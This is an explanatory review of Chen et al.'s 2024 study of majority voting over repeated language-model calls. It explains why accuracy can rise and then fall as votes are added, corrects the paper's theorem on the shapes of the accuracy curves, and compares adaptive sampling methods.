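# When More Votes Lower Accuracy: Chen et al. (2024) on Majority Voting over Language Model Calls

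## What the paper measured

Majority voting is a simple way to get a more reliable answer from a language model by asking it the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. Each request to the model is a *call*. Every call takes time and money, so users have to decide how many to make. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported that on several sets of test questions, accuracy rose over the first calls and then fell as the number of calls increased further.

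A preprint of the paper and the NeurIPS 2024 version report the same experiments, and the results below appear in both.

### Voting over repeated calls

Repeated calls can return different answers because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It writes one small piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and then picking one. At a *temperature* setting of zero, it always picks the most probable piece, and higher settings make less probable pieces more likely to be picked. When the model reasons through several sentences before answering, one different word near the start can change the conclusion. Users can also vary the prompt between calls by rewording it or by putting different solved examples ("few-shot examples") before the question.

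Chen and colleagues study two procedures. The first, *Vote*, makes K calls on a *query*, meaning one test question with a known correct answer, and returns the most frequent answer. Other authors call this self-consistency. Vote breaks ties arbitrarily. If it does so by coin toss, two calls are exactly as accurate as one, so any gain requires at least three. Suppose each call is right with probability p. Both calls are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the coin toss picks the right answer half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

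*Filter-Vote* uses a language model as a judge to check answers before the vote. Each of the K calls returns an answer with an explanation. The judge reads the question and each answer, looks for problems, and then labels the answer correct or wrong. Only answers labeled correct go into the vote, but if there are none, all K answers do. Suppose five calls return B, B, B, C and C. Vote returns B. If the judge passes only one B and both Cs, Filter-Vote returns C. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the judge is.

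Both procedures need answers that can match, so Chen and colleagues used only tasks with a few possible answers and posed every query as a multiple-choice question. The study does not cover chat or essay writing, where two answers rarely match.

Earlier work gave good reason to expect that more votes would produce better answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency in 2022, improved the step-by-step reasoning of Google's PaLM model by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common conclusion. Google later reported a state-of-the-art result for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, using CoT@32, a scheme that takes a majority vote over 32 calls. Chen and colleagues describe Gemini's scheme in their conference slides as slightly more complex than Vote. AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, loosely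 resembles Filter-Vote in that it generates up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filters them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent provided the broadest evidence for "more is better" in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024). They voted over up to 40 samples per query with Llama2-13B, Llama2-70B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested each model on two mathematics benchmarks, a chess task, MMLU and a programming benchmark, and averaged each result over ten runs. Because two correct programs rarely match word for word, for programming they kept the candidate most similar to all the others. Forty samples beat one in all fifteen pairings of model and task. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.59 to 0.70 on MMLU. Llama2-13B rose from 0.35 to 0.59 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, which was higher than the 0.54 that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with a single call. Some gains were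 tiny. Llama2-70B rose from 0.12 to 0.13 on chess, well within the reported error.

None of this rules out accuracy that rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Li and colleagues report an average MMLU score, which can go up while accuracy on one subject goes down. Accuracy can also be higher with 40 samples than with one but highest with ten, although their plotted curves include the sizes in between and show broadly steady gains.

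### Four test sets and a filter

The experiments cover both procedures on four test sets. All of them use one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-0125.

| Test set | Queries | Content | Curves, as the text describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school physics | 151 | Exam questions | Vote rises, then falls; Filter-Vote falls, then rises |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Questions in 38 categories, such as health and law, that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods | Vote's best score beats Filter-Vote's best; shapes only plotted |
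| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Shapes only plotted |
| AVeriTeC | 500 | Claims to check against four possible verdicts | Both rise, then fall |

Chen and colleagues set the temperature at 0.1, reasoning that all the tasks are objective and have clear correct answers. They prompted the model to analyse each question step by step and then answer with a letter. The printed prompt contains no solved examples. They asked the model each question 400 times and stored the answers, about 666,000 in all. To simulate a vote with K calls, they drew K of the 400 stored answers at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and checked whether the majority was right. They repeated this 1,000 times for each K and averaged the results.

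To explain the curves, the team called a query *easy* if the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, and *hard* if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Unlimited voting gets easy queries right and hard ones wrong. These labels depend on how likely the model is to give each answer, not on how difficult a person would find the question.

The physics result is unusual because the two procedures produced accuracy curves with opposite shapes from the same model and the same 151 questions. For Vote, 53% of the questions were easy and 47% hard. For Filter-Vote, which depends on the most likely answer among those that pass the judge, the split was 56% to 44%, so the judge moved a net four or five questions from hard to easy. With both procedures, accuracy rose with K on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones, and the curve for the whole set combines these two trends.

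The clearest pair of examples comes from AVeriTeC, where each query is a claim and the model must choose whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough to decide. On the claim that forty percent of Iowa's energy resources come from renewables, 67% of single calls gave the correct verdict, "supported", while 29% chose "not enough evidence" and 4% "conflicting evidence". With enough votes, the correct verdict is almost certain to win. The second claim was that all US ballots arriving after election day will be thrown out. Only 34% of calls gave the correct verdict, "refuted", while 56% chose "not enough evidence" and 10% "conflicting evidence", so a vote over hundreds of calls has almost no chance of getting this claim right.

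In the NeurIPS text on AVeriTeC, Chen and colleagues mistakenly write that more calls raise performance on relatively difficult queries and lower it on relatively easy ones. The reverse is correct, according to their definitions, the caption of the accompanying figure and the two claims above.

Neither the preprint nor the NeurIPS version gives the size of any rise or fall in accuracy in its text. Both show the curves only as plots, without a table of accuracies, so an exact figure would have to come from the data the team released with its code. The omission is awkward because the paper's main empirical finding is a drop in accuracy. On the physics set, a drop of two percentage points would mean three fewer correct answers.

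### How much weight the measurements bear

The plots have no error bars. On the required NeurIPS checklist, Chen and colleagues answer "No" to the question about statistical significance, citing the size of their datasets, which they put at "a few hundred to a thousand samples". Two of the four test sets are smaller, with 151 and 198 queries.

The 1,000 simulated runs average out the luck of which stored answers go into a vote, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. With accuracy near 50%, the luck of the questions gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points on 151 questions and about 2 on 500. A comparison between two values of K is more precise because both use the same questions, so much of this luck cancels. How much more precise depends on how many questions change their result between the two values. The team could have settled this by redrawing the questions as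 it redrew the answers, but the paper reports no such check. It is therefore hard to say how confidently to expect the same shape on another 151 physics questions.

The right-hand end of the curves has a different problem. On AVeriTeC the number of calls runs from 2 to 1,000, but each query has only 400 real answers, so larger votes reuse some of them. The random error in an answer's share of the vote has a variance proportional to 1/K for K fresh calls, and to roughly 1/K + 1/400 for K calls drawn from a fixed pool of 400. At K = 1,000 the sum is 0.0035, so the far end of the curve shows, on average, what a vote of about 286 fresh calls would do. Redrawing more answers from the pool can't raise that equivalent above 400. This stretches the horizontal axis but should not turn a rise in accuracy into a fall.

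A pool of 400 can also mislabel close queries. If the model's true shares are 50% for the correct answer and 45% for a wrong one, the wrong answer will outnumber the correct one in about 15% of such pools, and an easy query will be labeled hard. Some hard queries are also labeled easy, so the overall split of 53% to 47% on physics may well be about right even if some individual labels are wrong.

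The breakdown into easy and hard queries is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it is true by construction. The queries are grouped by whether the correct answer or a wrong one leads, so with enough votes accuracy has to end near 100% on the easy group and near zero on the hard group. The experiments add information about the size of each group and how fast its accuracy changes, which determine whether overall accuracy ever falls as votes are added.

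The NeurIPS version gives no reason for choosing high-school physics from MMLU's dozens of subjects. With that many subjects, a few would probably show a peak whatever the general pattern. This is less of a concern for the other three test sets, which are well-known benchmarks in their own right, though the text never describes the shape of the curve for two of them. The team also ran all four at a single temperature, so the paper doesn't show how temperature affects the curve.

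Every answer came from GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, a model from early 2024 that is far weaker than those now in use. Whether a query is easy or hard depends on the model and the prompt. A better model would find some of the 47% of physics queries that were hard easy instead, which would change the curve.

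## Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Accuracy on a test set can rise and then fall with more votes because the set mixes queries that voting helps with queries that it hurts, and the gains and losses shrink at different rates. A single query with only two possible answers can't produce this pattern, because each extra vote either always helps or always hurts the chance of answering it correctly.

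### One query, two answers

Suppose each call is correct with probability p, independently of the other calls, and every incorrect call gives the same wrong answer. Two calls are no more accurate than one, four are no more accurate than three, and so on, so only odd numbers of calls matter here. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives a short argument for this. Discarding one vote at random from an even number leaves any majority in place and turns a tie into a win for either side with equal probability, as a coin toss would.

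Adding two votes to an existing 2M − 1 can change the result only if the original margin was one vote, which can happen in two ways. Below, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

- The correct answer was behind by M − 1 votes to M, and both new votes are correct. This has probability C(2M − 1, M) · p^(M+1) · (1 − p)^M.
- The correct answer was ahead by M votes to M − 1, and both new votes are wrong. This has probability C(2M − 1, M) · p^M · (1 − p)^(M+1).

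Subtracting the losses from the gains gives the change in accuracy in going from 2M − 1 to 2M + 1 calls:

C(2M − 1, M) · (p(1 − p))^M · (2p − 1)

Chen and colleagues prove the same formula as Lemma 6 of the NeurIPS version, by manipulating beta functions instead of counting votes.

Only the last factor can be negative, so every step raises accuracy if p is above 1/2 (an easy query) and lowers it if p is below 1/2 (a hard one).

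The middle factor controls how quickly the steps shrink. After many calls, each step is close to 4p(1 − p) times the one before. That multiple is 0.51 for p = 0.85, so the gains roughly halve each time. For p = 0.4 it is 0.96, so the losses hardly shrink. The nearer p is to 1/2, the longer the vote stays close, and the longer two extra votes have a real chance of changing the result. Accuracy on queries with p near 1/2 starts changing in small steps, because 2p − 1 is small, but it keeps changing for a long time.

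### Mixing easy and hard queries

Chen and colleagues combine the two kinds of query in a simplified test set. A share α of the queries is easy, with each call correct with probability p₁ > 1/2. The rest are hard, with probability p₂ < 1/2. The accuracy over the whole set with K calls per query, F(K), is the weighted average of the two groups, and so is each step:

C(2M − 1, M) · { α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁(1 − p₁))^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂(1 − p₂))^M }

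The first term in the braces is the gain on easy queries, and the second is the loss on hard ones. If the probability of a correct answer is closer to 1/2 on hard queries than on easy ones, the gain can exceed the loss at first and then fall below it as more calls are added.

Take a set in which 60% of queries are easy, with p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Calls | Easy queries | Hard queries | Whole set |
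|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17.4% | just under 67.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

When the number of calls rises from one to three, easy queries add 5.4 percentage points to overall accuracy and hard queries subtract 1.9. From three to five calls, the gain is 2.0 points and the loss is 1.4. From five to seven, the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 1.1, so overall accuracy starts to fall. By 21 calls, a user would pay 21 times as much as for a single call and get slightly lower accuracy.

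As K grows without limit, majority voting gets only the easy queries right, so F(K) tends to α, which is 60% in this example. Compared with a single call, accuracy on the easy queries rises by 15 points, which adds 9 points to overall accuracy. Accuracy on the hard queries falls by 40 points, which subtracts 16, because a single call gets some of them right by chance but the majority of many calls almost never does.

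With only two types of query, the accuracy curve can change direction at most once. The ratio of the gain to the loss changes by the same factor at every step, p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)), so it can cross 1 only once. Here the factor is 0.53, and the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.5 to 0.8. With more than two types, the curve can change direction several times.

### The four shapes, and an error in the printed theorem

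Two comparisons determine the shape. One is whether the first step, from one call to three, is a gain or a loss. Setting M = 1 in the formula shows that it is a gain when α is greater than 1 − 1/t, where

t = 1 + p₂(1 − p₂)(1/2 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)(p₁ − 1/2))

The other factor is which type of query has a probability of a correct answer closer to 1/2, because that type has the larger effect on accuracy in the later steps. Accuracy must eventually fall if p₁ + p₂ > 1, since the hard queries are then closer to 1/2, and must eventually rise if p₁ + p₂ < 1, since the easy queries are closer.

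Together these give four regimes. Chen and colleagues also list four in Theorem 2 of the NeurIPS version, but attach the wrong conditions to them.

| Condition | Correct shape | Shape in the printed theorem |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ > 1 and α > 1 − 1/t | Rises, then falls | Only rises |
| p₁ + p₂ > 1 and α < 1 − 1/t | Only falls | Both "only falls" and "rises, then falls" |
| p₁ + p₂ < 1 and α > 1 − 1/t | Only rises | Both "only falls" and "falls, then rises" |
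| p₁ + p₂ < 1 and α < 1 − 1/t | Falls, then rises | Only falls |

If α equals 1 − 1/t, the first step is zero, and after it the curve only falls (when p₁ + p₂ > 1) or only rises (when p₁ + p₂ < 1). The last column has double entries because the theorem's condition for a steady fall contains an "or", which makes two of the theorem's cases overlap. The proof has "and" there, but changing the word in the theorem would not repair it.

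The worked example refutes the printed theorem. In it, p₁ + p₂ = 1.25 and 1 − 1/t is about 0.35, well below α = 0.6, so the printed theorem implies that accuracy should rise with every extra pair of calls. Accuracy actually peaks at five calls. Even without the step formula, a curve that starts at 67% and tends to 60% can't always be rising.

The mistake in the proof is easy to find. Chen and colleagues derive the step formula correctly and then claim that p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)) is greater than 1 when p₁ + p₂ > 1. It is less than 1, because

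p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − p₁ − p₂)

and the right-hand side is negative whenever p₁ + p₂ > 1. They make the opposite mistake for p₁ + p₂ < 1. Swapping the two labels throughout the proof makes all four of its conclusions correct, so the correction needs nothing beyond their own Lemma 6. As printed, the proof doesn't even match the theorem. For p₁ + p₂ > 1 and α < 1 − 1/t, it concludes that accuracy falls and then rises, where the theorem has it rising and then falling.

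The team's own simulations also support the corrected version. Chen and colleagues simulated Vote on artificial two-type test sets in which 40%, 50% or 60% of the queries were easy, and they describe the results for three pairs of p₁ and p₂:

- **0.85 and 0.4.** They report a rise followed by a fall. All three shares of easy queries are above the threshold of 0.35, so the corrected regimes give this shape each time. The printed theorem gives a steady rise.
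- **0.85 and 0.1.** The threshold is about 0.45. They report a steady rise with 60% easy queries and a fall followed by a rise with 40%, as the corrected regimes require. The printed theorem gives neither a steady rise in the one case nor a recovery in the other.
- **0.65 and 0.1.** They report a fall followed by a rise, without giving the share of easy queries. With a threshold of about 0.51, the corrected regimes produce this shape at 40% and 50%, though at 50% the dip is only 0.2 points. The printed theorem gives a steady fall at both shares, which is impossible because accuracy starts at 32% and 37.5% and tends to 40% and 50%.

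A figure caption in the NeurIPS version repeats the theorem's mistaken conditions, under which accuracy is less likely to rise and then fall when the share of easy queries, α, is larger. The caption's closing sentences correctly describe this pattern as more common when α is large.

No later version fixes the theorem. The March 2024 preprint by Chen, Davis and colleagues, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, has the same conditions, and the June revision keeps the flawed proof. Chen and colleagues had posted no further revision as of August 2025. Liu cites the paper's regimes without mentioning the error, but Liu's own analysis of reversals agrees with the corrected regimes. In one of Liu's examples, a single call is correct with probability 0.9 on 70% of queries and 0.4 on the other 30%. Accuracy starts at 75%, peaks at five calls and then falls toward 70%, but under the printed theorem it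 would always rise.

The error leaves the basic explanation intact but changes the practical advice. Accuracy rises and then falls when there are enough easy queries for the first added calls to raise it, and when the chance of a correct answer is closer to 50% on the hard queries than on the easy ones. Chen and colleagues summarize this case as a task that is easy overall but has a large fraction of hard queries, but too many hard queries would remove the initial rise. Someone who applied the printed theorem to the worked example would keep adding calls, and accuracy would fall from 71% towards 60%. The paper's formula for the best number of calls contains the same wrong condition.

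A mixture of easy and hard queries is not enough to make a curve turn. The abstract of the March preprint suggested that it was, but the NeurIPS abstract more carefully states that a turn "can emerge". Two of the four regimes have no turn. If p₁ + p₂ is exactly 1, the gains on easy queries and the losses on hard ones fade at the same speed, so the curve only rises, only falls or stays flat. For instance, a set split equally between queries with p₁ = 0.7 and queries with p₂ = 0.3 scores 50% however many votes are used.

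It is harder to judge how well the model explains the real curves. Chen and colleagues write that the theorem explains the shapes they measured, but it covers only Vote, with two answers and two levels of difficulty. For the physics questions, they report how many queries were easy and how many were hard, but not how far the queries in each group were from an even vote. The group sizes alone don't determine the curve's shape. The team could have used the stored answers to check whether the hard questions were closer to an even vote than the easy ones.

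### Three or more answers

When a query has several possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes. The March preprint defined an easy query as one with p above 1/2, which is too strict for such queries. If 40% of calls give the correct answer and two wrong answers get 30% each, the vote will still settle on the correct answer as the number of calls grows without limit.

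The NeurIPS version therefore replaces that definition with a measure of difficulty, the share of the most common wrong answer minus the share of the correct one. A query is hard if this value is positive and easy if it is negative. Of the two AVeriTeC claims described earlier, the Iowa claim scores −0.38 and the ballots claim scores +0.22. Chen and colleagues set aside exact ties, where the value is zero and unlimited voting settles on neither outcome.

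For Filter-Vote, Chen et al. calculate the same difference using only the answers that pass the judge. Suppose the correct answer has 40% of calls, one rival has 50% and a third option has 10%. The difficulty for Vote is +0.10. If the judge passes 80% of correct answers and half of wrong ones, the correct answer makes up about 52% of what remains and the rival 40%. The difficulty for Filter-Vote is about −0.11, so a query that is hard for Vote is easy for Filter-Vote. A judge that approves a persuasive wrong answer more often than the correct one can make an easy query hard.

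This measure determines whether unlimited voting answers a query correctly, but not how accuracy changes as calls are added. Liu shows that the correct answer's share doesn't determine that change either, because the split among wrong answers also matters. Suppose each call gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If one wrong answer accounts for the other 60%, a vote over three calls is right 35.2% of the time and unlimited voting is always wrong. If two wrong answers account for 30% each, a vote over three calls is right 42.4% of the time, with ties broken at random, and unlimited voting is always right.

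Scattered wrong answers can even make a hard query improve at first. Let the correct answer have 30% of calls, one rival 35%, and 35 other answers 1% each. The rival leads, so the query is hard. With one call, accuracy is 30%. Three calls can return the correct answer in two ways:

- At least two of the three votes are correct, which has probability 21.6%.
- One vote is correct and the other two name different wrong answers, which has probability 32.8%. The random tie-break then picks the correct answer a third of the time, adding 10.9%.

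Accuracy is 32.5% with three calls and 39.2% with five, but it falls to zero in the limit. The first few extra votes mainly reduce the chance that one of the 35 stray answers wins, from 35% with one call to 28% with three and 11% with five. Both leading answers win more often as a result. The rival's small lead over the correct answer begins to decide the result only later, so accuracy on this one query rises and then falls, even without a mixture of easy and hard queries.

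With random tie-breaking, three calls are more accurate than one exactly when the sum of the squared shares of all answers, including the correct one, is smaller than the correct answer's share. Here the sum is 0.216 and the correct answer's share is 0.30, so accuracy rises. An easy query can never lose accuracy in going from one call to three, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest share, which belongs to the correct answer. A hard query can gain with as few as three options. For example, if the correct answer has 36%, its rival 37% and the third option 27%, accuracy rises by less than one point.

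Chen and colleagues write that more calls continuously lower performance on hard queries. That is strictly true only with two possible answers, and many of their real test questions have more. On physics, accuracy for the hard group fell as calls increased, so any hard questions that improved at first were too few, or improved too little, to reverse the group's trend. The ballots claim from AVeriTeC shows the more damaging pattern, in which a single wrong verdict dominates. Its squared answer shares add up to 0.44, which is more than the correct answer's share of 0.34, so accuracy falls from the first step.

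## Predicting the best number of calls

In the two-type model, a short formula gives the number of calls at which accuracy peaks, but real test sets need a fitted curve. Both methods depend on queries with known answers, and making a few calls on each one shows less about votes over many calls than one might expect.

### A formula for two types of query

Accuracy peaks where the gain on easy queries stops exceeding the loss on hard ones. Setting the step from 2M − 1 to 2M + 1 calls to zero gives

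α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁(1 − p₁))^M = (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂(1 − p₂))^M

Taking logarithms gives M. Chen and colleagues double it to get a number of calls, in both the March preprint and the NeurIPS version:

K* = 2 · log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the worked example (α = 0.6, p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.4), the first bracket is 5.25 and the second is 1.88, so K* is 5.24, while the true peak is at five calls.

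Chen and colleagues say that the formula holds "up to rounding". The exact rule, when p₁ + p₂ > 1, is to halve the formula's value, round down, double the result and add one. Here 5.24 becomes 2.62, then 2, then 5. Rounding down picks out the last step that is still a gain, and that step ends at five calls. If the formula gives less than 2, even the first step is a loss and a single call is best. (The proof prints the factor of two twice, which would put the peak at 11 calls. The formula in the theorem is right.)

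The best number of calls, K*, rises with the share of easy queries, α, but only with the logarithm of the odds α/(1 − α). With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, K* is 3 when half the queries are easy, 5 at 60%, 11 at 90% and 19 at 99%. Chen and colleagues write that K* grows with α "up to 1 − 1/t", but the growth starts at that threshold. This error repeats the reversed condition in their theorem on the four shapes.

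The peak is more sensitive to p₁ and p₂. If easy queries are almost as close to an even vote as hard ones, the second logarithm is near zero and K* is large. Lowering p₁ from 0.85 to 0.65 in the worked example moves the peak from 5 calls to 31.

### The simulated test

Chen and colleagues tried the formula on 15 artificial two-type test sets. They say that for each set they sampled 100 queries, estimated α, p₁ and p₂ from them, and compared the formula's answer with the best number of calls in a simulation. They report an exact match in all 15 cases, with the best number of calls ranging from 1 to 30.

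Six of those values are even, which is surprising. When ties are broken at random, an even number of calls can at most share the highest accuracy with the odd number just below it.

| α | p₁ | p₂ | Formula | Reported best | True best | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 4.14 | 4 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 3.96 | 4 | 3 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 0.26 |
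| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 3.94 | 4 | 3 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 3.87 | 4 | 3 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 30.32 | 30 | 31 | under 0.01 |

The reported number of calls is one too high in three rows and one too low in three others. The clearest case is the third row, where one and two calls both score 57.5% and three calls score 57.8%. The nine odd entries are all correct.

All 15 entries equal the formula's value at the true parameters, rounded to the nearest whole number with a minimum of one. The estimated parameters match the entries much less well. For α = 0.5, p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.4, the printed estimates give 12.2, or at most 14.2 after allowing for rounding in the estimates, but the table has 15. The table therefore seems to use the true parameters, in which case it doesn't test whether 100 sampled queries are enough. The exact match with simulation is also hard to accept, because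 accuracy in the last row differs by only about 0.003 percentage points between 30 and 31 calls, far too little to detect by averaging 1,000 runs.

None of this lowers accuracy much, because the curves are flat near their peaks. In the 12.2 case, someone who used the estimates would make 13 calls instead of 15 and lose about 0.02 points.

### Fitting a curve to real queries

Real queries have more than two levels of difficulty and often more than two possible answers. For these, Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each query. The March preprint sets out the procedure:

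1. Collect several answers to each labeled query and find the most common one.
2. Treat the query as easy if that answer is correct, and as hard if it is not.
3. Measure the accuracy of voting on that query at a few values of K. For a hard query, choose c₁, c₂ and c₃ so that exp(−c₁K − c₂√K + c₃) fits those accuracies as closely as possible. For an easy query, fit one minus that expression.
4. Average the fitted curves over all queries and pick the K with the highest predicted accuracy.

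With two possible answers, the exponential form is a reasonable approximation because the chance that the less likely answer wins shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of votes grows. For more answers, and for Filter-Vote, Chen and colleagues use it as an approximation without deriving it. In the NeurIPS version, c₁ and c₂ are positive, so each query's curve can only rise or only fall. The model therefore can't describe a hard query on which scattered wrong answers let accuracy rise at first before falling.

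On the artificial test sets, Chen et al. fitted the model to accuracy at one to five calls and predicted accuracy up to 100. Both versions of the paper give the mean squared error as between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, but the grid of errors in the NeurIPS version reaches 5.65 × 10⁻⁴, a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. That worst case has p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.4 and 40% easy queries, and its accuracy rises by only 0.7 points before it falls. In the worked example, the typical error is 1.9 points, while the true accuracies from three to nine calls all lie within 0.8 points of each other. The errors are averages over 1 to 100 calls and may be smaller near the peak, but predictions this rough may follow a curve's overall shape without locating its peak.

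In the NeurIPS version, the team fitted the model on the real test sets at 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 calls, adding 20 for AVeriTeC, and predicted accuracy at 100 randomly chosen numbers of calls. The March preprint used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 calls on three other MMLU subjects. Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as accurate but show them only in plots and give no error figure. The fit was weaker for Filter-Vote than for Vote, and they suggest this may be because filtering allows more complicated curves.

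Neither version describes a test on queries left out of the fit. Measuring accuracy at 100 calls also takes a large pool of answers, and the NeurIPS experiments stored 400 per query. Anyone with such a pool can estimate the curve by redrawing votes from it, without the model. The model would save money if it could extrapolate from about five calls per query, but Chen and colleagues tested that only on artificial queries.

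### What a few calls per query can reveal

A predicted K* applies only to queries like the labeled ones, answered by the same model with the same prompt. The number of calls made on each labeled query also limits the prediction, and adding labeled queries doesn't remove that limit.

Suppose a developer makes J calls on each of many two-answer queries and counts the correct ones. Let p be the chance that a call on a given query is correct. The counts determine the average of p over the queries, the average of p², and so on up to p^J. Accuracy with K calls, for odd K, is the average of a polynomial in p whose highest power is K, so the counts determine it for every odd K up to J. Liu proves that they don't determine accuracy beyond J calls without a restriction on the mix of difficulties, because two sets of queries can produce the same counts but differ in accuracy when more calls are made.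 The two-type model is one such restriction. It has three unknowns, so three calls per query are enough in principle if there really are only two types.

Two calls per query can still be enough for some decisions. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) calculates the full range of voting accuracies consistent with the results of two calls. Three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the worked example, these make up 34.5% and 15.75% of pairs, so the condition just holds. Liu's formulas place accuracy between 67.8% and 75.4% with three votes (the true value is 70.4%) and between 37% and 100% with unlimited votes (the true value is 60%). A developer with this information could safely move from one call to three but could not tell whether hundreds of calls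 would raise accuracy or greatly reduce it.

A single K* may also be a poor summary of the curve. In one of Liu's examples, 7/12 of queries are always answered correctly, 5/24 have p = 0.6 and 5/24 have p = 0.2. Accuracy starts at 75%, falls to 73.8% at five calls and eventually climbs to 79.2%. A developer who tested up to five calls would conclude that one call was best. Liu also constructs a population whose curve changes direction infinitely often, though this requires infinitely many levels of difficulty that approach p = 1/2. With finitely many levels, the curve eventually stops changing direction.

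With more than two possible answers, counts of right and wrong answers can be nearly useless for predicting a vote's accuracy. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, imagine a question with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct, and a vote over nine drawn from the 20. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ, though the counts of right and wrong responses are the same in both cases.

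Gui and colleagues then asked whether such records could show that 17 votes beat 9. Even when the records included the number of invalid responses and the number of answer options, they could not tell whether the extra votes raised or lowered average accuracy for any of the four model settings on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark, or for 13 of 14 other sets of responses. The complete records showed mostly small changes, with gains of 0.19 to 0.56 points on SuperGPQA and changes ranging from a 0.22-point loss to a 3.33-point gain elsewhere.

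Keeping the answers themselves solves this problem. Gui and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the count of each answer in the stored pool to compute the exact average over all possible votes of a given size. Chen and colleagues stored the answers, so their fitted curves avoid the problem. The K* formula still has it, because it describes each type of query by a single probability of being correct.

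### Choosing a number for each query

Using the same number of calls for every query in a test set is a compromise between easy and hard queries. The March preprint proposes many calls for queries that look easy and only a few for those that look hard. In the worked example, if difficulty could be judged perfectly, unlimited calls on easy queries and one call on each hard query would give 76% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the best fixed number of calls.

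Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge a question's difficulty. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each question with the voting system's answer, asked whether the question was difficult for the system, and compared the results with always guessing the more common class.

| Subject | Always the commoner class | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (college) | 60.6% | 51.5% | 71.7% |
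| Mathematics (college) | 57.6% | 58.6% | 65.7% |
| Business ethics | 64.6% | 55.5% | 67.6% |

GPT-4 scored 3 to 11 points higher than the constant guess. GPT-3.5 scored one point higher than the constant guess on mathematics and nine points lower on the other two subjects. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so GPT-4's lead on business ethics is about three questions.

Predicting difficulty with around 70% accuracy would do little to raise the system's accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on both easy and hard queries in the worked example, and the system makes five calls on queries judged easy and one on the rest. The system's accuracy is then 71.2%, almost the same as with five calls on every query, although the average number of calls falls to 3.2. The NeurIPS version leaves out the experiment and lists predicting difficulty without querying the model as an open problem.

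Most work on adapting the number of calls does the opposite. *Make Every Penny Count* (2024) has the model rank questions by difficulty, then gives fewer samples to the easy ones and more to the hard ones. The two proposals conflict because their aims differ. Chen and colleagues want to avoid votes that a wrong answer will win. Adaptive sampling tries to reach the result of a full vote with fewer samples, so it gives more of them to close votes, which take longer to settle. *PETS* (2026), for instance, divides a budget among questions so that the results agree as closely as possible with those of full self-consistency. Other methods certify statistically that an answer is the model's most common one, according to the review in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026). These methods would certify a wrong answer on a hard query, because the model's most common answer there is wrong.

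Adaptive methods save many calls. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several on five benchmarks, using two 7-billion-parameter models and at most 16 calls per question. The paper's own method, also called CGES, weights each answer by the model's confidence in it and stops making calls when one answer is far enough ahead.

| Method | Basis for the number of calls | Average calls | Average accuracy | Accuracy on GPQA |
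|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | None | 16.0 | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | Last four answers agree | 9.1 | 72.5% | 48.0% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | Agreement so far | 8.6 | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency | Ranking by difficulty | 5.2 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| CGES, cheapest version | Confidence in each answer | 6.7 | 72.5% | 47.9% |

CGES reduced the number of calls most where the model was reliable. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, it needed 2.4 calls to score 94.1%, against 94.2% for the full vote. On GPQA it needed 12.4 calls and scored two points below the full vote, because the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The comparison somewhat favors CGES, since Aghazadeh and colleagues chose its stopping threshold on each benchmark by comparing its accuracy with the full vote's.

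Using the model's confidence could in principle lead to the correct answer on a hard query, if the model is more confident in its rare correct answers than in its frequent wrong ones. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that in that case CGES settles on the correct answer given enough calls, and they show an example. In their averaged results, though, no method beat the fixed vote.

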